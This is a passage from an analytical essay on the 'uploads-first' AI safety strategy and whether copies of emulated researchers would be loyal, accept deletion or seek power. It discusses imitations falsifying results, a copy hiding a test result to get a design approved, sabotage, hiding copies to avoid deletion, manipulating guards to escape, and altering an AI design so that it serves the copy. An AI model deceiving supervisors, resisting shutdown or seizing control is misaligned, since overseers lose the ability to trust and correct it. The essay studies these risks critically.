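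The weak necessity claim is that it is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent that shares a person's aims without building it around an emulation of her. For example, a program that learns what she wants by watching her would need an ever more detailed model of her, until the model was an emulation. The strong claim is that only an emulation could be perfectly aligned with her. Wyeth finds the strong claim plausible because he thinks a person's values are about as complicated as her mind, so the only way to find out exactly what she values is to run the mind. If these claims are right, someone without a scanner should build a program that gradually learns to emulate the person.

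His practical plan faces a problem that Yudkowsky illustrates with an alien actress. A program that predicts a person has to know how likely each of her possible remarks was, which is harder than making one remark as a copy of her would. Training rewards prediction, so it might produce something that, like the actress, is cleverer than the person it plays and doesn't share her aims. Cohen and Hutter have argued that imitation learning probably won't cause human extinction, but Wyeth suspects that it isn't safe by default with very large neural networks.

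Wyeth proposes to make the prediction easier. Developers would give the program live recordings from the person's brain, along with other bodily measurements, so that the data nearly determined her next action. Predicting her would then take no more intelligence than simulating her. During training, they would supply older and older recordings, so that the program had to reproduce more of her thinking itself. They would also train it from scratch, because Wyeth doesn't want to start with a language model, which has learned to predict the writing of enormous numbers of people and may already be cleverer than the person in dangerous ways. He thinks the hardest part is making sure the program has to predict only the person and not the world around her, which would take a very carefully constructed setting.

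The plan therefore needs a lot of data from a living brain, though not a map of it. The plan would probably also produce weaker AI than ordinary methods do with the same computing power. Wyeth hopes that sped-up emulations could do alignment research a hundred times faster, but only if governments or companies pause the more dangerous kinds of AI in the meantime.

Wei Dai doubted that a program trained on a person's behaviour in familiar situations would go on behaving like her in new ones, a long-standing weakness of machine learning on which he knew of little progress. Wyeth answered that this kind of generalisation was improving quickly in practice and that theorists were beginning to understand it. A harder problem is that a person also learns, so the program would have to reproduce how she changes her mind. Wyeth agrees that nobody yet has the theory for that. Sceptics of imitation compare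 the task with copying AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games by playing against itself. Training on its moves might reproduce how well it plays, but they think that making something that learns as it does would require rebuilding its learning method. By the same reasoning, a program trained on a researcher's papers and conversations might reproduce what she knows now much better than how she discovers things.

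Dai also doubted the link between a person and her copy. Some people want to be powerful or wise themselves, and a copy's success wouldn't satisfy them. Others don't care about having a copy and would be content with any AI that brought about a good world. Dai also questioned why the few people the plan begins with would upload everyone else once they were in charge, and called the plan scary partly because power corrupts. Wyeth said he would try to upload many others in the second batch and wouldn't make himself the world's sole ruler, but this is reassuring only if one already trusts him.

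### Unfaithful and faithful failures

An imitation can go wrong by differing from the person or by copying her flaws. Suppose an honest, careful researcher finds it hard to admit that a design doesn't work after she has put years into it. For every thousand of her own flawed designs, she approves ten that she would have rejected from anyone else. Her first imitation has the same weakness, and in another 50 cases out of a thousand it falsifies the test results, which she would never do.

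Her colleagues collect more recordings and train the imitation for longer. The falsified results fall from 50 to five and then to none, but the ten bad approvals remain. Further training on her behaviour will not remove them, because she makes such approvals herself, and an imitation that made only two would be a less accurate copy of her. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's guarantee has the same limit, since it compares the imitator with the person it learned from. If she makes a mistake one time in a hundred, the imitator can make it about as often and still satisfy the theorem.

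A rate of ten in a thousand may be harmless in an office where somebody else checks the work. It is more serious when the imitation makes ten thousand such decisions a week and copies of it check them. The project has to fix this by how it arranges the work. For example, a version of her that never spent years on the design could review it more impartially.

Someone could instead try to imitate only the good parts of her. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a defender of another approach argues for this, objecting that Christiano's 2012 proposal simulates the whole person, including all her biases. He would rather identify the process by which people reason about values and extrapolate from that alone. This might remove the bad approvals, but it requires a theory of which parts of a mind reason well, and copying someone was appealing in large part because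 it didn't require one.

The two kinds of failure are hardest to tell apart in situations the person has never faced. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, participants worried that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would be no safer. If the researcher's imitation began lying to its managers after they started a thousand copies of it, the managers could not tell whether the training had gone wrong or she would have lied too, because there would be no record of her in that position.

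## What it would mean for a copy to be loyal

Whether a copy would stay loyal depends on what counts as loyalty. A copy who stops work because she thinks the project has become dangerous disobeys her managers, but she may be doing what they chose her to do.

If loyalty means continuing to serve the purpose for which people trusted you even when you could get away with doing otherwise, then a copy's loyalty depends on what she would do if her guards left. A century of honest work under guard doesn't show whether she is loyal or merely careful, because her record would look the same either way.

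The philosopher John Kleinig gives a similar definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty*. A loyal person sticks with a relationship or group that she values for its own sake, and protects its interests, or at least doesn't harm them, even when that requires some sacrifice. Kleinig disagrees with the legal scholar George Fletcher, who thought loyalty always involves a rival whom the loyal person would refuse to follow. Someone who gets up at two in the morning to collect a friend whose car has broken down is loyal, though the only temptation was to stay in bed. An emulated researcher would face both kinds of temptation. A rival project might offer her better hardware and more freedom, or she might be sick of the work after 80 subjective years.

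### Obedience, shared values and human values

A copy who does what her managers tell her is obedient, but not necessarily loyal, since she may follow instructions only when someone is watching. A loyal person can also disobey. Kleinig's example is a loyal opposition, which criticises openly but stops short of rebellion. He also reports Fletcher's remark that a dog distracted by a burglar's steak hasn't betrayed its owner, because the fault lies in its training. A project that edited its copies until they followed every order would have something like very well-trained dogs. That might be good enough for some jobs, but the strategy was supposed to provide researchers with their own judgement.

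Loyalty is different from shared values. Two rival projects may both want AI to be safe without being loyal to each other, and a lawyer can serve a client faithfully while disliking everything he stands for. If a loyal copy thought a competitor would do the job better, she would first try to fix her own project, while a copy who only shared the project's values would have reason to leave at once.

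Having human values is even weaker evidence of loyalty. Chalmers and Salamon expect emulations to have human values, but nearly everyone who has cheated an employer or sold a state secret had them too.

### Whom she would be loyal to

A copy might owe loyalty to the project, its funders, humanity and the original person, and these loyalties may conflict. The funders may want a commercial advantage. If the original person survived the scan, she may come to disagree with the copy about nearly everything. Her wishes at the time of the scan still matter, because the copy remembers agreeing to the work.

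Humanity seems the natural object of a copy's loyalty, since the strategy exists for its benefit. Kleinig sees no reason in theory why someone couldn't be loyal to the whole human race. He mentions Victor Frankenstein, who decided not to make a companion for his monster because it would put humanity at risk. The strategy needs people who, like him, could build something dangerous but decline to. But humanity gives no instructions and cannot dismiss anyone, so a copy who answers only to humanity is in practice following her own judgement.

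A more workable arrangement is for the copy's loyalty to depend on the project's purpose. She serves the project because it is trying to make AI safe for everyone, and she no longer owes it her loyalty if it stops trying.

Some philosophers would object that people can be loyal only to people and groups, and that the right word for devotion to a purpose is commitment or integrity. This is partly a dispute about words, but attachments to people tend to be stronger than attachments to causes, so a copy devoted to AI safety in general may put her family or her fellow copies first if she has to choose.

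### Refusal, deception and capture

Suppose a copy concludes after decades of subjective work that the project's research will help someone build the dangerous AI it was supposed to prevent. She tells her managers and refuses to continue. She is no longer obedient, but she is still loyal, even if she is wrong about the danger, because she is serving the purpose for which they trusted her and has left them free to argue with her.

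Telling outsiders is a harder case. Kleinig suggests that whistle-blowers should act only as a last resort, when the wrongdoing is serious, the evidence could withstand public scrutiny and disclosure has some chance of working. A copy's speed makes it hard to judge when she has reached that point. If a board takes a week to consider a complaint, a copy running at 1,000 times normal speed waits 19 subjective years for the answer, unless someone slows or pauses her. Her disclosure might also give the research to a rival.

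An emulated researcher's managers can restart her from a snapshot saved before she had doubts, and keep changing her assignments until they get a copy who doesn't object. Salamon joked that Big Brother could keep people's goals in place by restarting them from disk. A project that restarted researchers this way would select for copies who don't notice problems. If nine copies in ten refuse to continue, the managers should treat that as evidence about the project, though it is weaker than nine independent opinions because the copies began as the same person.

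A copy might believe that her design is safe and that her supervisors are about to cancel it out of excessive caution, with a rival only months behind. Suppose she hides one doubtful test result so that they will approve it. She gains nothing for herself and sincerely thinks she is saving everyone's life. If loyalty meant only devotion to the mission, she would be loyal.

The researcher's supervisors trusted her to find out whether designs were safe and to report honestly, because they couldn't check centuries of work themselves. Nobody trusted her with the decision to launch. A loyal copy therefore has to serve the purpose of her work within the limits she accepted. The copy may argue, refuse or resign, but she must be honest with her supervisors and leave some decisions to other people.

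Requiring honesty might occasionally lead to disaster, because a copy's supervisors might be making a fatal mistake that only a lie could prevent. But they can't tell whether a copy is lying because she is right or because she has fooled herself, and she may not be able to tell either. A project that depends on its copies' reports therefore has good reason to prefer honest copies.

In the third case, other people take over the project. A government might seize it, or thieves might steal a copy's saved state and run it on their own machines. A loyal copy refuses to work for them, while one that is only obedient works for whoever gives the orders. Subjects appalled by a corrupt king used to say that they remained loyal to the kingship, and a copy could likewise remain loyal to the project's purpose.

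To refuse, however, she has to know what has happened. A copy started from a snapshot remembers nothing that happened after it was saved, and everything she learns comes through channels that other people control. Thieves could tell her that no time has passed and that she still works for the same people, and the more loyal she was, the harder she would work for them. She could also make the opposite mistake. If she decides for herself when the project has fallen into the wrong hands, she may decide that it has whenever a legitimate new director changes course. The project could reduce both risks by agreeing in advance how control may pass to new people, for instance with digital signatures from several people she knew before the scan, though this would work only if the thieves didn't have the keys.

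Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an army, police force and civil service made up of billions of copies of one saved state, all with the same motives. He notes that they could enforce either a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime. Loyal copies would make either government more secure, so whether their loyalty is good depends on the purpose it serves.

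### From a trustworthy person to a trustworthy copy

The strategy assumes that if a person is trustworthy, her copy will be too. This follows only with three further premises:

1. The copy is accurate in character as well as in skill.
2. Its situation is like those in which the person earned people's trust.
3. Her good behaviour did not depend on outside checks, such as the law or the risk of losing her job.

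In an online discussion in 2010, Shulman gave a reason to believe the premise about accuracy. He thought emulation was relatively all-or-nothing, so an emulation that worked at all would probably have motives close to the original's, though he allowed for some damage. This is plausible for large errors, because a badly wired brain probably couldn't do mathematics either, but it is less convincing for small ones. Some brain injuries change a person's character while leaving memory and intelligence mostly intact, and errors in the emulation might do the same.

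The premise about situations is weaker. People trusted the researcher while she had a body, friends and one life to manage. Even if a copy's circumstances didn't change her, running many copies for a long time would create far more opportunities for her to go wrong. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that even the friendliest person can be angry and abusive on a bad day. Suppose she would do something seriously vindictive on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. She would seem trustworthy over an ordinary career. But a hundred copies, each working for 500 subjective years, would live through about 18 million days and do something seriously vindictive on roughly 1,800 of them.

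A good record is weak evidence of loyalty if the person had strong reasons to behave well anyway. Suppose that ten out of 100 candidates would betray the project if they could get away with it, and that 95 per cent of such people keep a clean record under normal supervision. After years of supervised work, an average of 99.5 candidates would have clean records, and 9.5 of them would still betray the project, a proportion barely below the original ten per cent. If the project could instead run a test in which candidates believed nobody was watching, and only 20 per cent of the would-be traitors passed, two would remain among 92 candidates, or about two per cent.

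The project could run tests of this kind on copies. Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations, and observing their software directly. But a copy might know about the tests. If the original heard how the project works before her scan, any copy who finds an unlocked door will suspect that someone is watching, and the testers will learn less from her honesty.

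Copying one person also concentrates the remaining risk. If two per cent of candidates are disloyal and the project hires 1,000 different people, it gets about 20 disloyal people and 980 colleagues who might catch them. If it makes 1,000 copies of one person, there is a two per cent chance that every copy is disloyal. A participant in the 2010 discussion wanted to upload 1,000 different engineers, psychologists, philosophers and business people so that the others could stop any who turned out to be sociopaths.

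### Dearnaley's objection and the better-known quantity

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment, thinks that some supporters of uploading confuse having human values with being aligned with other humans. Stalin had human desires, but he was not aligned with the citizens of Russia. Dearnaley argues that if people were aligned with each other, nobody would have invented locks or police. He distinguishes wanting things for yourself from wanting other people to get what they want, which he calls love and considers rare. He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but says a truly aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would stay alive only to keep helping, a standard that even the best parents don't meet.

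Dearnaley considers uploading more dangerous than AI because uploads would have ordinary human selfishness and more power to act on it. Laws keep people in order, though imperfectly, because nobody is much more capable than everybody else. Uploads could run faster, copy themselves and perhaps improve their own minds. Whoever improved fastest could dominate everyone, including the other uploads. He thinks aligning uploads would be technically harder than aligning an AI, and somebody would also have to persuade all of them to accept the treatment. He concludes that the uploads-first strategy has the order backwards, because only an aligned AI much smarter than the uploads could police them.

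Dearnaley's objection is mainly to a society in which many people upload and enhance themselves. The uploads-first strategy starts with a few chosen researchers in one project and needs them only to be loyal, which is a much lower standard than his. Hospitals, similarly, work well with doctors who want to be paid. But his point about the law applies fully to the project. If its copies think 1,000 times faster than any police officer, the project will have to replace the law with its own checks, probably by having copies watch each other.

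His preferred order also assumes that people can align an AI without the help of emulations. If they can't, the choice is between imperfect humans and an AI whose motives nobody chose. In his 2010 comments on this comparison, Shulman described emulations as a tiny region in the space of possible AI designs, but one that people know much more about because they have a long record of human behavior. Some designs for de novo AI might be easier to make safe than an emulation and others harder, so anyone who doesn't know which design will come first should be very uncertain about how hard it will be to make safe. He also thought that the brain's tangled design might slow self-improvement.

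Being less uncertain about emulations doesn't make them safer. Suppose the chance of disaster is between 20 and 40 per cent with emulations and between five and 95 per cent with an unknown AI. Taking the middle of each range, emulation is safer, at 30 per cent against 50. If the range for AI is five to 35 per cent, AI is safer, at 20 per cent, although we are still less certain about it. Shulman's argument therefore depends on Salamon's claim that most possible goals for a powerful AI would be fatal to us. The argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2010, because developers have since built and studied large language models, though it is uncertain how much these reveal about the motives of much more powerful systems.

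Familiar motives can also be worse than strange ones. A contributor to the 2010 discussion observed that a sociopath might enjoy torturing people, while an AI that cared only about making paperclips would have little interest in it. People can at least prepare for greed, resentment and factions, because they have seen them before.

### Good reasons to turn against the project

A copy of good character could also turn against the project. She might live on a closed computer, unable to contact her family, with no legal rights, and belong to whoever holds her file. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent being slaves or second-class citizens just as anyone else would. He thinks people who foresaw such treatment would refuse to be uploaded, except perhaps to escape death, and would campaign for upload rights while still alive.

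He proposes that a person and all her copies share one vote and one set of human rights. This would stop anyone from winning elections by copying themselves, but it doesn't suit a research project very well, because each of 1,000 copies would do a full researcher's work but have only a thousandth of a vote.

Copies may not even have the right to quit. The economist Bryan Caplan argued with Hanson on Econlib in 2017 about how people would treat emulations. He offered to bet that no country of more than ten million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not apply the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. Most people who praise vegetarianism still eat meat, and he expected an even wider gap between what people told surveys about emulations being human and how they treated them. If he is right, the copies would have a serious grievance.

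Screening would probably miss this danger. Nothing in the researcher's earlier life shows how she behaves when someone owns her, and a strong sense of justice might make her more likely to rebel, especially on behalf of the other copies. Those copies would share her complaint and her way of thinking, so they would need little persuading to act together. Kleinig notes that loyal people often expect loyalty in return, and that an organisation can forfeit its claim to their loyalty by how it behaves. A mistreated copy who openly stops work may therefore not be disloyal. If she expects her managers to answer an open refusal by restarting her from an earlier snapshot, secret sabotage may seem like her only way to protest.

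The researcher's consent before the scan helps, since the copy remembers giving it. But people who volunteer for long expeditions sometimes regret it, even though they eventually come home. A project could offer its copies a comfortable simulated retirement whenever they wanted to stop. Running them at normal speed would take little processing power, although each would still need its own memory. Letting them go free is much harder, because a copy who left would take her knowledge of how to build dangerous AI with her. Retired copies would therefore have to stay confined, and confinement may have been their original complaint.

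## Whether copies would accept being deleted

A project that can't safely release its retired copies could delete them instead, and it would also have economic reasons to delete most copies long before they retired. Shulman set out these reasons in his 2010 paper on superorganisms, by which he means groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He argued that such groups would outproduce emulations who each want to go on living, and that competition would therefore favour them. For the uploads-first strategy, the copies' willingness to be deleted matters most, because a researcher who doesn't want to be deleted has a reason to work against the people who plan to delete her.

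### What willingness is worth

People work much better at some times than at others, depending on how tired, distracted or bored they are, and they do no work while asleep. An emulation's managers could save her state regularly and pick the snapshot from which she works best. For each short job, they would start a copy from that snapshot, delete her when she finished, and give the hardware to a fresh copy. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour.

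Suppose a project has 1,000 test reports to check, and a researcher at her best can check one in an hour. Her managers save her state at nine in the morning, when she is rested and has just read the instructions. They start 1,000 copies from that state, and each copy checks one report, writes a page of findings and ends at ten. The job takes 1,000 hours of running time.

Suppose they give all the reports to a single copy who lives continuously. She works eight hours in every 24 and averages 60 per cent of her best pace, so she needs 1,667 working hours, or about 208 days. The hardware also has to run her while she rests, for a total of 5,000 hours. The short-lived copies do the same work with a fifth of the computing.

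After the copies are deleted, 1,000 pages of findings remain, but nobody remembers writing them. The thousandth copy is also no better at the job than the first. If the job needs ten hours of background reading, one copy can do it, and the managers can save her state again and start the thousand copies from there, for a total of 1,010 hours. Shulman proposed this for longer jobs. It doesn't help when something in report 400 should change how she reads report 401, which is common in research.

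Shulman expected a bigger gain from experiments on training. Experimenters could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, test them all, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. With 1,000 copies, month-long courses and one copy kept each time, twelve rounds would delete 11,988 copies, each with a month of experience that nobody else would remember. If the best method in each round raised the person's output by two per cent, it would end up about 27 per cent higher. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman thought most alterations would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

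Agreeing to be a failed experiment for a month, perhaps in distress, is a much bigger commitment than agreeing to one good hour of work. A project shouldn't assume that copies who volunteered to check reports have also volunteered for such experiments.

### Why competition would favour the willing

Hanson had already argued that copying would push wages down close to the cost of running an emulation. Shulman added that at such low wages, even a modest advantage is decisive. In the example, a short-lived copy needs one hour of machine time to check a report, while the continuous worker needs five. Once competition pushes the price of checking a report towards the cost of one machine-hour, the continuous worker can't pay for her hardware, even if she does the job well.

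Willing groups would also depend less on the law to limit copying. An improved emulation who copied herself without limit would soon drive down her own wage and recover little of what the improvement had cost. Software companies use copyright to prevent unlimited copying, but pirates would have far more to gain from stealing a worker than from stealing a program. Copies with the same stable values could agree not to multiply too much, and spend the profits on more experiments.

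A government could ban the practice, but Shulman thought that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks. A country that allowed the practice would then quickly outgrow its neighbours, which might drop their own bans to keep up. He also imagined a war in which whoever strikes first destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attackers. People who care about their own survival would see a 90 per cent chance of death, while members of a superorganism would regard the losses much like ordinary turnover, since they could replace them as soon as they had built new hardware. He concluded that self-sacrificing emulations would come to predominate unless some worldwide authority controlled the competition.

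This argument is about an entire economy, and the process it describes would take some time even at that speed. The first emulation project would have only the people it had chosen to scan. It would still face similar pressure, because a project short of hardware and six months ahead of a rival would badly want to do five times as much work on the same machines.

### Relation R and the soldier

Shulman thought many combinations of beliefs and values, including some that people already hold, would lead emulations to accept deletion. He didn't think it mattered which of them did, and he described two main kinds.

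The first is a view about personal identity. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is Relation R rather than identity. He defined Relation R as "psychological connectedness and/or continuity, with the right cause". Two people at different times are connected if they have direct psychological links, as when one remembers what the other did or carries out what the other intended. They are continuous if overlapping chains of strong connections join them. You may have few direct links to yourself at the age of five, but a chain of closely linked days runs from that child to you.

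At ten o'clock, two of the report-checking copies both remember the researcher's childhood and want what she wanted at nine, but neither remembers what the other has done since then. Each has strong links to the nine o'clock state, so they are joined by a chain that runs back from ten to nine and then forward again. The definition Shulman quotes leaves open whether such a chain counts. A copy who thinks it does can regard her deletion as the loss of an hour. If she thinks the chain has to run forward, nothing that matters about her last hour carries on after ten.

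Shulman repeated Hanson's comparison of deletion to forgetting a drunken party. Sedation is a closer comparison. Some sedatives leave patients awake and able to talk during a procedure they won't remember, and people agree to this without much dread. But a sedated patient keeps thinking as the drug wears off, whereas a deleted copy stops. The comparison may make the forgetting easier for copies to accept, but it gives little reason to think they would accept the end of their thinking.

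A second reason a copy might accept being deleted is devotion to a cause. Shulman wrote that a soldier who would give her life for her country might do so a hundred million times, provided that other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Someone who judges actions only by their results might also accept being replaced by an emulation who would do more good.

Each copy has to accept deletion only once. But if each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of refusing, about 100,000 of the hundred million would refuse, and the chance of at least one refusal among the 1,000 report-checkers would be 63 per cent. In practice the refusals wouldn't be independent, because a thought that makes one copy refuse is likely to occur to many others.

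Shulman also argued that even an emulation who cared only about her own future selves would want those selves to care about each other. Suppose that A is about to split into B and C, and cares about both equally. If B gives up two days of running time, C will gain three. A favors the trade before the split because it gives her successors one more day in total. But once B exists, she cares about her own future and not C's, so she refuses. A therefore has a reason to change herself before the split, perhaps with methods discovered in the training experiments, so that B will agree to the trade.

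The arithmetic is right, but it gives A a reason for the deletion, and B is the one who has to go through with it. If the change to B's motives fails, she has no reason of her own to do so. An uploads-first project would also be altering the motives of someone it chose because it trusted her existing ones.

### What philosophers think about teletransporters

Shulman cited the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers to show that people might accept the first kind of view. The organisers asked whether a person survives Parfit's teletransporter, a machine that destroys the person's body and builds a functionally identical one somewhere else. They repeated the question in 2020 and added one about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

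| Case and respondents | Survives (%) | Dies (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, about 100 leading departments, 2009 | 36.2 | 31.1 | 32.7 |
| Teletransporter, comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0 | 34.3 | 29.7 |
| Teletransporter, wider group, 2020 | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |
| Digital emulation, wider group, 2020 | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |

Opinion in the leading departments changed little in eleven years. The figure for death is higher in the wider group mostly because of how the organisers counted philosophers who skipped the question. The organisers left these philosophers out of the wider group's results but counted them as "other" in the leading departments' results. The emulation result is more striking, because about twice as many philosophers chose death as survival.

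Since the simplest kind of scan destroys the brain, most of these philosophers would probably say that it kills the volunteer. A project needs only a handful of volunteers and could look for them among the quarter or so who disagree. It could also accept someone who expected the scan to kill her and was willing to die for AI safety, but her copies would inherit her opinion. If she believed that the scan would end her life and begin someone else's, each copy would have reason to think she was a new person who was about to die.

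The teletransporter also doesn't settle whether copies who exist side by side would accept deletion. Shulman acknowledged that it concerns only a person's "descendants", the later selves who come from her, and not her "copy-siblings", who come from the same snapshot. The traveller who steps out of the machine remembers stepping in, so she has lost nothing, and nobody else has a claim to be her. The copy who checked report 1 remembers an hour that no other copy does. Deleting her wouldn't make the copy who checked report 2, who is already alive, any more like her.

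A philosopher can therefore consistently say that she would survive the teletransporter and that she would object to being deleted at ten o'clock. She might think that her future is whoever remembers being her, and nobody will remember being her as she is at ten o'clock. The survey is evidence that many thoughtful people hold broad views of survival, which is all Shulman claimed for it. It is not known how many of them would extend those views to a sibling copy, or would still hold them five minutes before their own deletion.

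### Contracts instead of devotion

Hanson agreed in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, that coordination is valuable, but he thought emulations could get most of the gains cheaply from property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation can agree before a copy exists that, for example, the copy will start with certain resources and end when she can no longer pay for her hardware. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and they managed without belonging to a superorganism. Hanson expected some selection for emulations who accept such deals peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to produce devotion to a group.

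He also thought Shulman had underestimated how hard it is to keep values shared. As Hanson read him, Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that designers could easily store in every part of a large system. Hanson doubted that anyone could separate values from the rest of a mind so cleanly. Values are more closely aligned within one brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

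Hanson added that even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination. A commenter on the Overcoming Bias post pointed out that the content of the copies' values matters more than whether they share them. A thousand copies who each put their own survival first would fight over the hardware despite having identical values.

He objects that starting every copy from one snapshot slows innovation. Copies who work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Suppose ten copies specialise in ten tasks and each scores 90 out of 100 on her own task, while the best all-rounder scores 70 on everything. If the managers delete the specialists and keep restarting the all-rounder, they lose 20 points on every task, but if they keep the specialists, the ten will become less alike over time.

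In an addition to the post, Hanson agreed with Shulman that it makes sense to train one emulation intensively and copy her for a range of similar jobs, and that the copies would find it somewhat easier to agree on values. But he saw no reason why this should lead to much more coordination on larger scales.

His objection about scale hardly affects an uploads-first project, which would have a few thousand copies of a few people and would be closer to a firm than a nation. The point about innovation is more damaging, because the project's purpose is to make discoveries. It might use one-hour copies to check results, but it would probably still need long-lived researchers to produce them.

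Contracts would do less for such a project than for an economy. The managers control the hardware, so they can end a copy's life on time whether or not she agrees, but a contract doesn't determine how she behaves until then. People usually keep agreements partly because they would lose wages, reputation or liberty if they broke them. A copy with ten minutes left has nothing her managers can take away, and she won't live to benefit from a pay rise. They could promise something to the copies who outlive her, but this would work only if she cared about those copies, so the project would still depend on the shared values that the contract was supposed to replace.

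### Copies for the afternoon

In *The Age of Em*, his book on the emulation economy, Hanson (2016) predicts that most emulations will be temporary copies whose owners delete them after a short task. He uses "spur" for a copy that starts at the beginning of a working day and retires or ends by its close. He expects spurs to do most of the work, often on tasks of about a subjective hour, and to cut costs by a factor of two or three, though he notes that they give up the chance to learn from their work.

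Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a short-lived copy, or "spur", as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. He also expects them usually to have a right to suicide. Other copies would live much longer, and whole teams would often start together and end or retire together. This might make the end easier to face, or it might give a team that changed its mind more people to resist with.

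Short-lived copies could also keep secrets. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer that sends out only a single yes or no. Suppose a researcher thinks a design is dangerous but can't explain why without revealing how to build it. She and an outside reviewer each put a copy of themselves into the safe. Her copy explains everything, the reviewer's copy decides whether she is right, the safe sends out the answer, and both copies are deleted. The reviewer learns whether he would agree with her if he knew what she knows. Shulman had a similar idea for arms inspectors, whose governments would regularly reset them to a saved state so that they couldn't take home what they had seen.

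For a safety project, this might be worth more than the computing it saves. It would let outsiders check secret work without anyone having to keep people who knew too much in permanent retirement. But it requires two copies to be deleted without trying to pass on something important, perhaps the most important thing they have ever learned. It also requires outside reviewers who have been emulated.

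Hanson predicts how spurs would feel in a competitive world, where people who couldn't bear to make spurs would have lost their jobs to people who could. By then emulations would also have grown up with the practice, or copied themselves many times, and most of their colleagues would think it normal. The first emulated researchers would come from a society where nobody had ever made a spur. They might adapt, as people have adapted to other strange working conditions, but the project couldn't count on the attitudes Hanson predicts, because the selection he derives them from wouldn't have happened yet.

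### Changing her mind at ten to ten

Suppose a researcher who has read Parfit and cares about the project signs the terms at nine, agreeing that her copies will be deleted. Her managers then save her state, but at 9:50 one of the copies no longer wants to be deleted.

A copy facing deletion may have noticed something in her report that suggests a new line of research, and know that she can't explain it on one page in ten minutes. Devotion to the cause doesn't settle what she should do, because she now believes the cause needs her. She would be right to ask for more time, and sensible managers would save her new state and let her continue. The more devoted she is, the harder she will argue, even if the idea is bad. She also has an obvious motive for overrating it, because she is about to end.

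Alternatively, she may be afraid. In that case, her views on identity will probably matter less to her than they did at nine o'clock, when deletion was an hour away and seemed like something that would happen to somebody else. She can still remind herself that 999 others have her childhood, her friends and her opinions, and that she would lose only an hour spent on a test report. That would be little comfort to a copy who had lived for ten years and married a colleague, since she would have far fewer direct psychological links to the snapshot. Anyone who accepts deletion on Parfit's grounds should therefore find it harder to accept the longer she has lived, so deletions that guard against changing values would have to come early to be tolerable.

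The copy remembers consenting. But medical researchers let volunteers leave a trial whenever they like, whatever they signed, because people can't be sure in advance how something will feel. In one respect the copy has a stronger case for leaving than a volunteer does, because 1,000 of the 1,001 people who will remember signing are deleted within the hour, and only the original researcher benefits from the finished work. They all knew this when they signed, which makes the deal fair as a lottery, but that doesn't make deletion easier to accept for a copy who already knows she lost.

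An emulated researcher can ask to live and still have the kind of loyalty the strategy needs, because nobody trusted her with safety research on the understanding that she would be indifferent to her own death. She would be disloyal if she falsified her findings so that the managers kept her running, or hid a copy of herself on another machine.

Which of these she does may depend on what she expects to happen if she asks to stay. If she knew when the snapshot was taken that managers always refuse, only deceit could save her. If she knew that they always agree, many more copies will ask, and the project will save less computing. Suppose that 50 copies in 1,000 ask to stay and each gets a simulated retirement. The retired copies would take little computing to run, but the project would gain 50 more of them every time it had 1,000 reports to check.

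Managers could stop a copy without erasing her. Hanson thinks emulations could afford to store an archive copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so keeping one final state per copy should be affordable too. A copy about to be stopped would then face something like a sleep with no promised waking, which many people would find much easier to accept than deletion. But the project would have to protect a growing archive of people who know its secrets, and a thief would need to steal only one of them to get at those secrets.

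The project could also test her willingness beforehand by running trial copies through the whole hour. If none of 100 trial copies complained, the true rate of refusal could still be as high as three per cent, or 30 refusals among 1,000 copies. The managers also couldn't tell whether the copies were content or had decided that complaining was useless. They would learn more if they offered each trial copy a real choice at ten to ten and kept running those who chose to stay.

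## Whether power would tempt a trusted researcher's copies

A copy who accepts deletion at ten o'clock could still use her last hour to take control of the project. The argument that copies might try this has three premises:

1. Copies who run fast and in large numbers could overpower the people who started them, and perhaps everyone else.
2. Some people who behave well under outside checks would not behave well without them.
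3. The copies would be beyond the reach of those checks.

The argument shows only that some people with good records would make dangerous copies, but if a project runs a thousand copies of one person, one bad choice is enough to make all of them dangerous. The premise about checks is hard to dispute, because police, courts and journalists can't keep up with people who think a thousand times faster. This is why Dearnaley thought laws would fail to restrain uploads.

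### What a captive research team could do

A copy running at 1,000 times normal speed experiences 2.7 years in a calendar day. If the managers go home for a three-day weekend, each copy has eight years to plan, and a group of 1,000 has 8,000 years in total.

Copies on a sealed computer can't hurt anyone directly, and the managers can cut the electricity. To get out, the copies would need a network connection or somebody outside willing to help. They would have years of subjective time to prepare for each conversation with a guard, so they might find such a person.

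The copies may not need to escape their computer to gain power. The managers want a design for an AI more capable than any person, and they can't check the centuries of reasoning behind it. A copy who altered the design so that the AI would serve her could wait for her managers to build it. Better computer security wouldn't prevent this, because handing over the design is her job.

### Seizing power for oneself or for everyone

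A copy might take control for selfish reasons, such as freedom, safety from deletion or revenge on managers who treated her badly. She might also do so because she thinks it is right. Suppose a rival is six weeks from launching an AI that she expects will kill everyone, and her managers have spent a month arguing about whether to warn the government. Her team could disable the rival's computers, along with everyone else's. She might take control to stop the launch, intending to give it back once the danger has passed.

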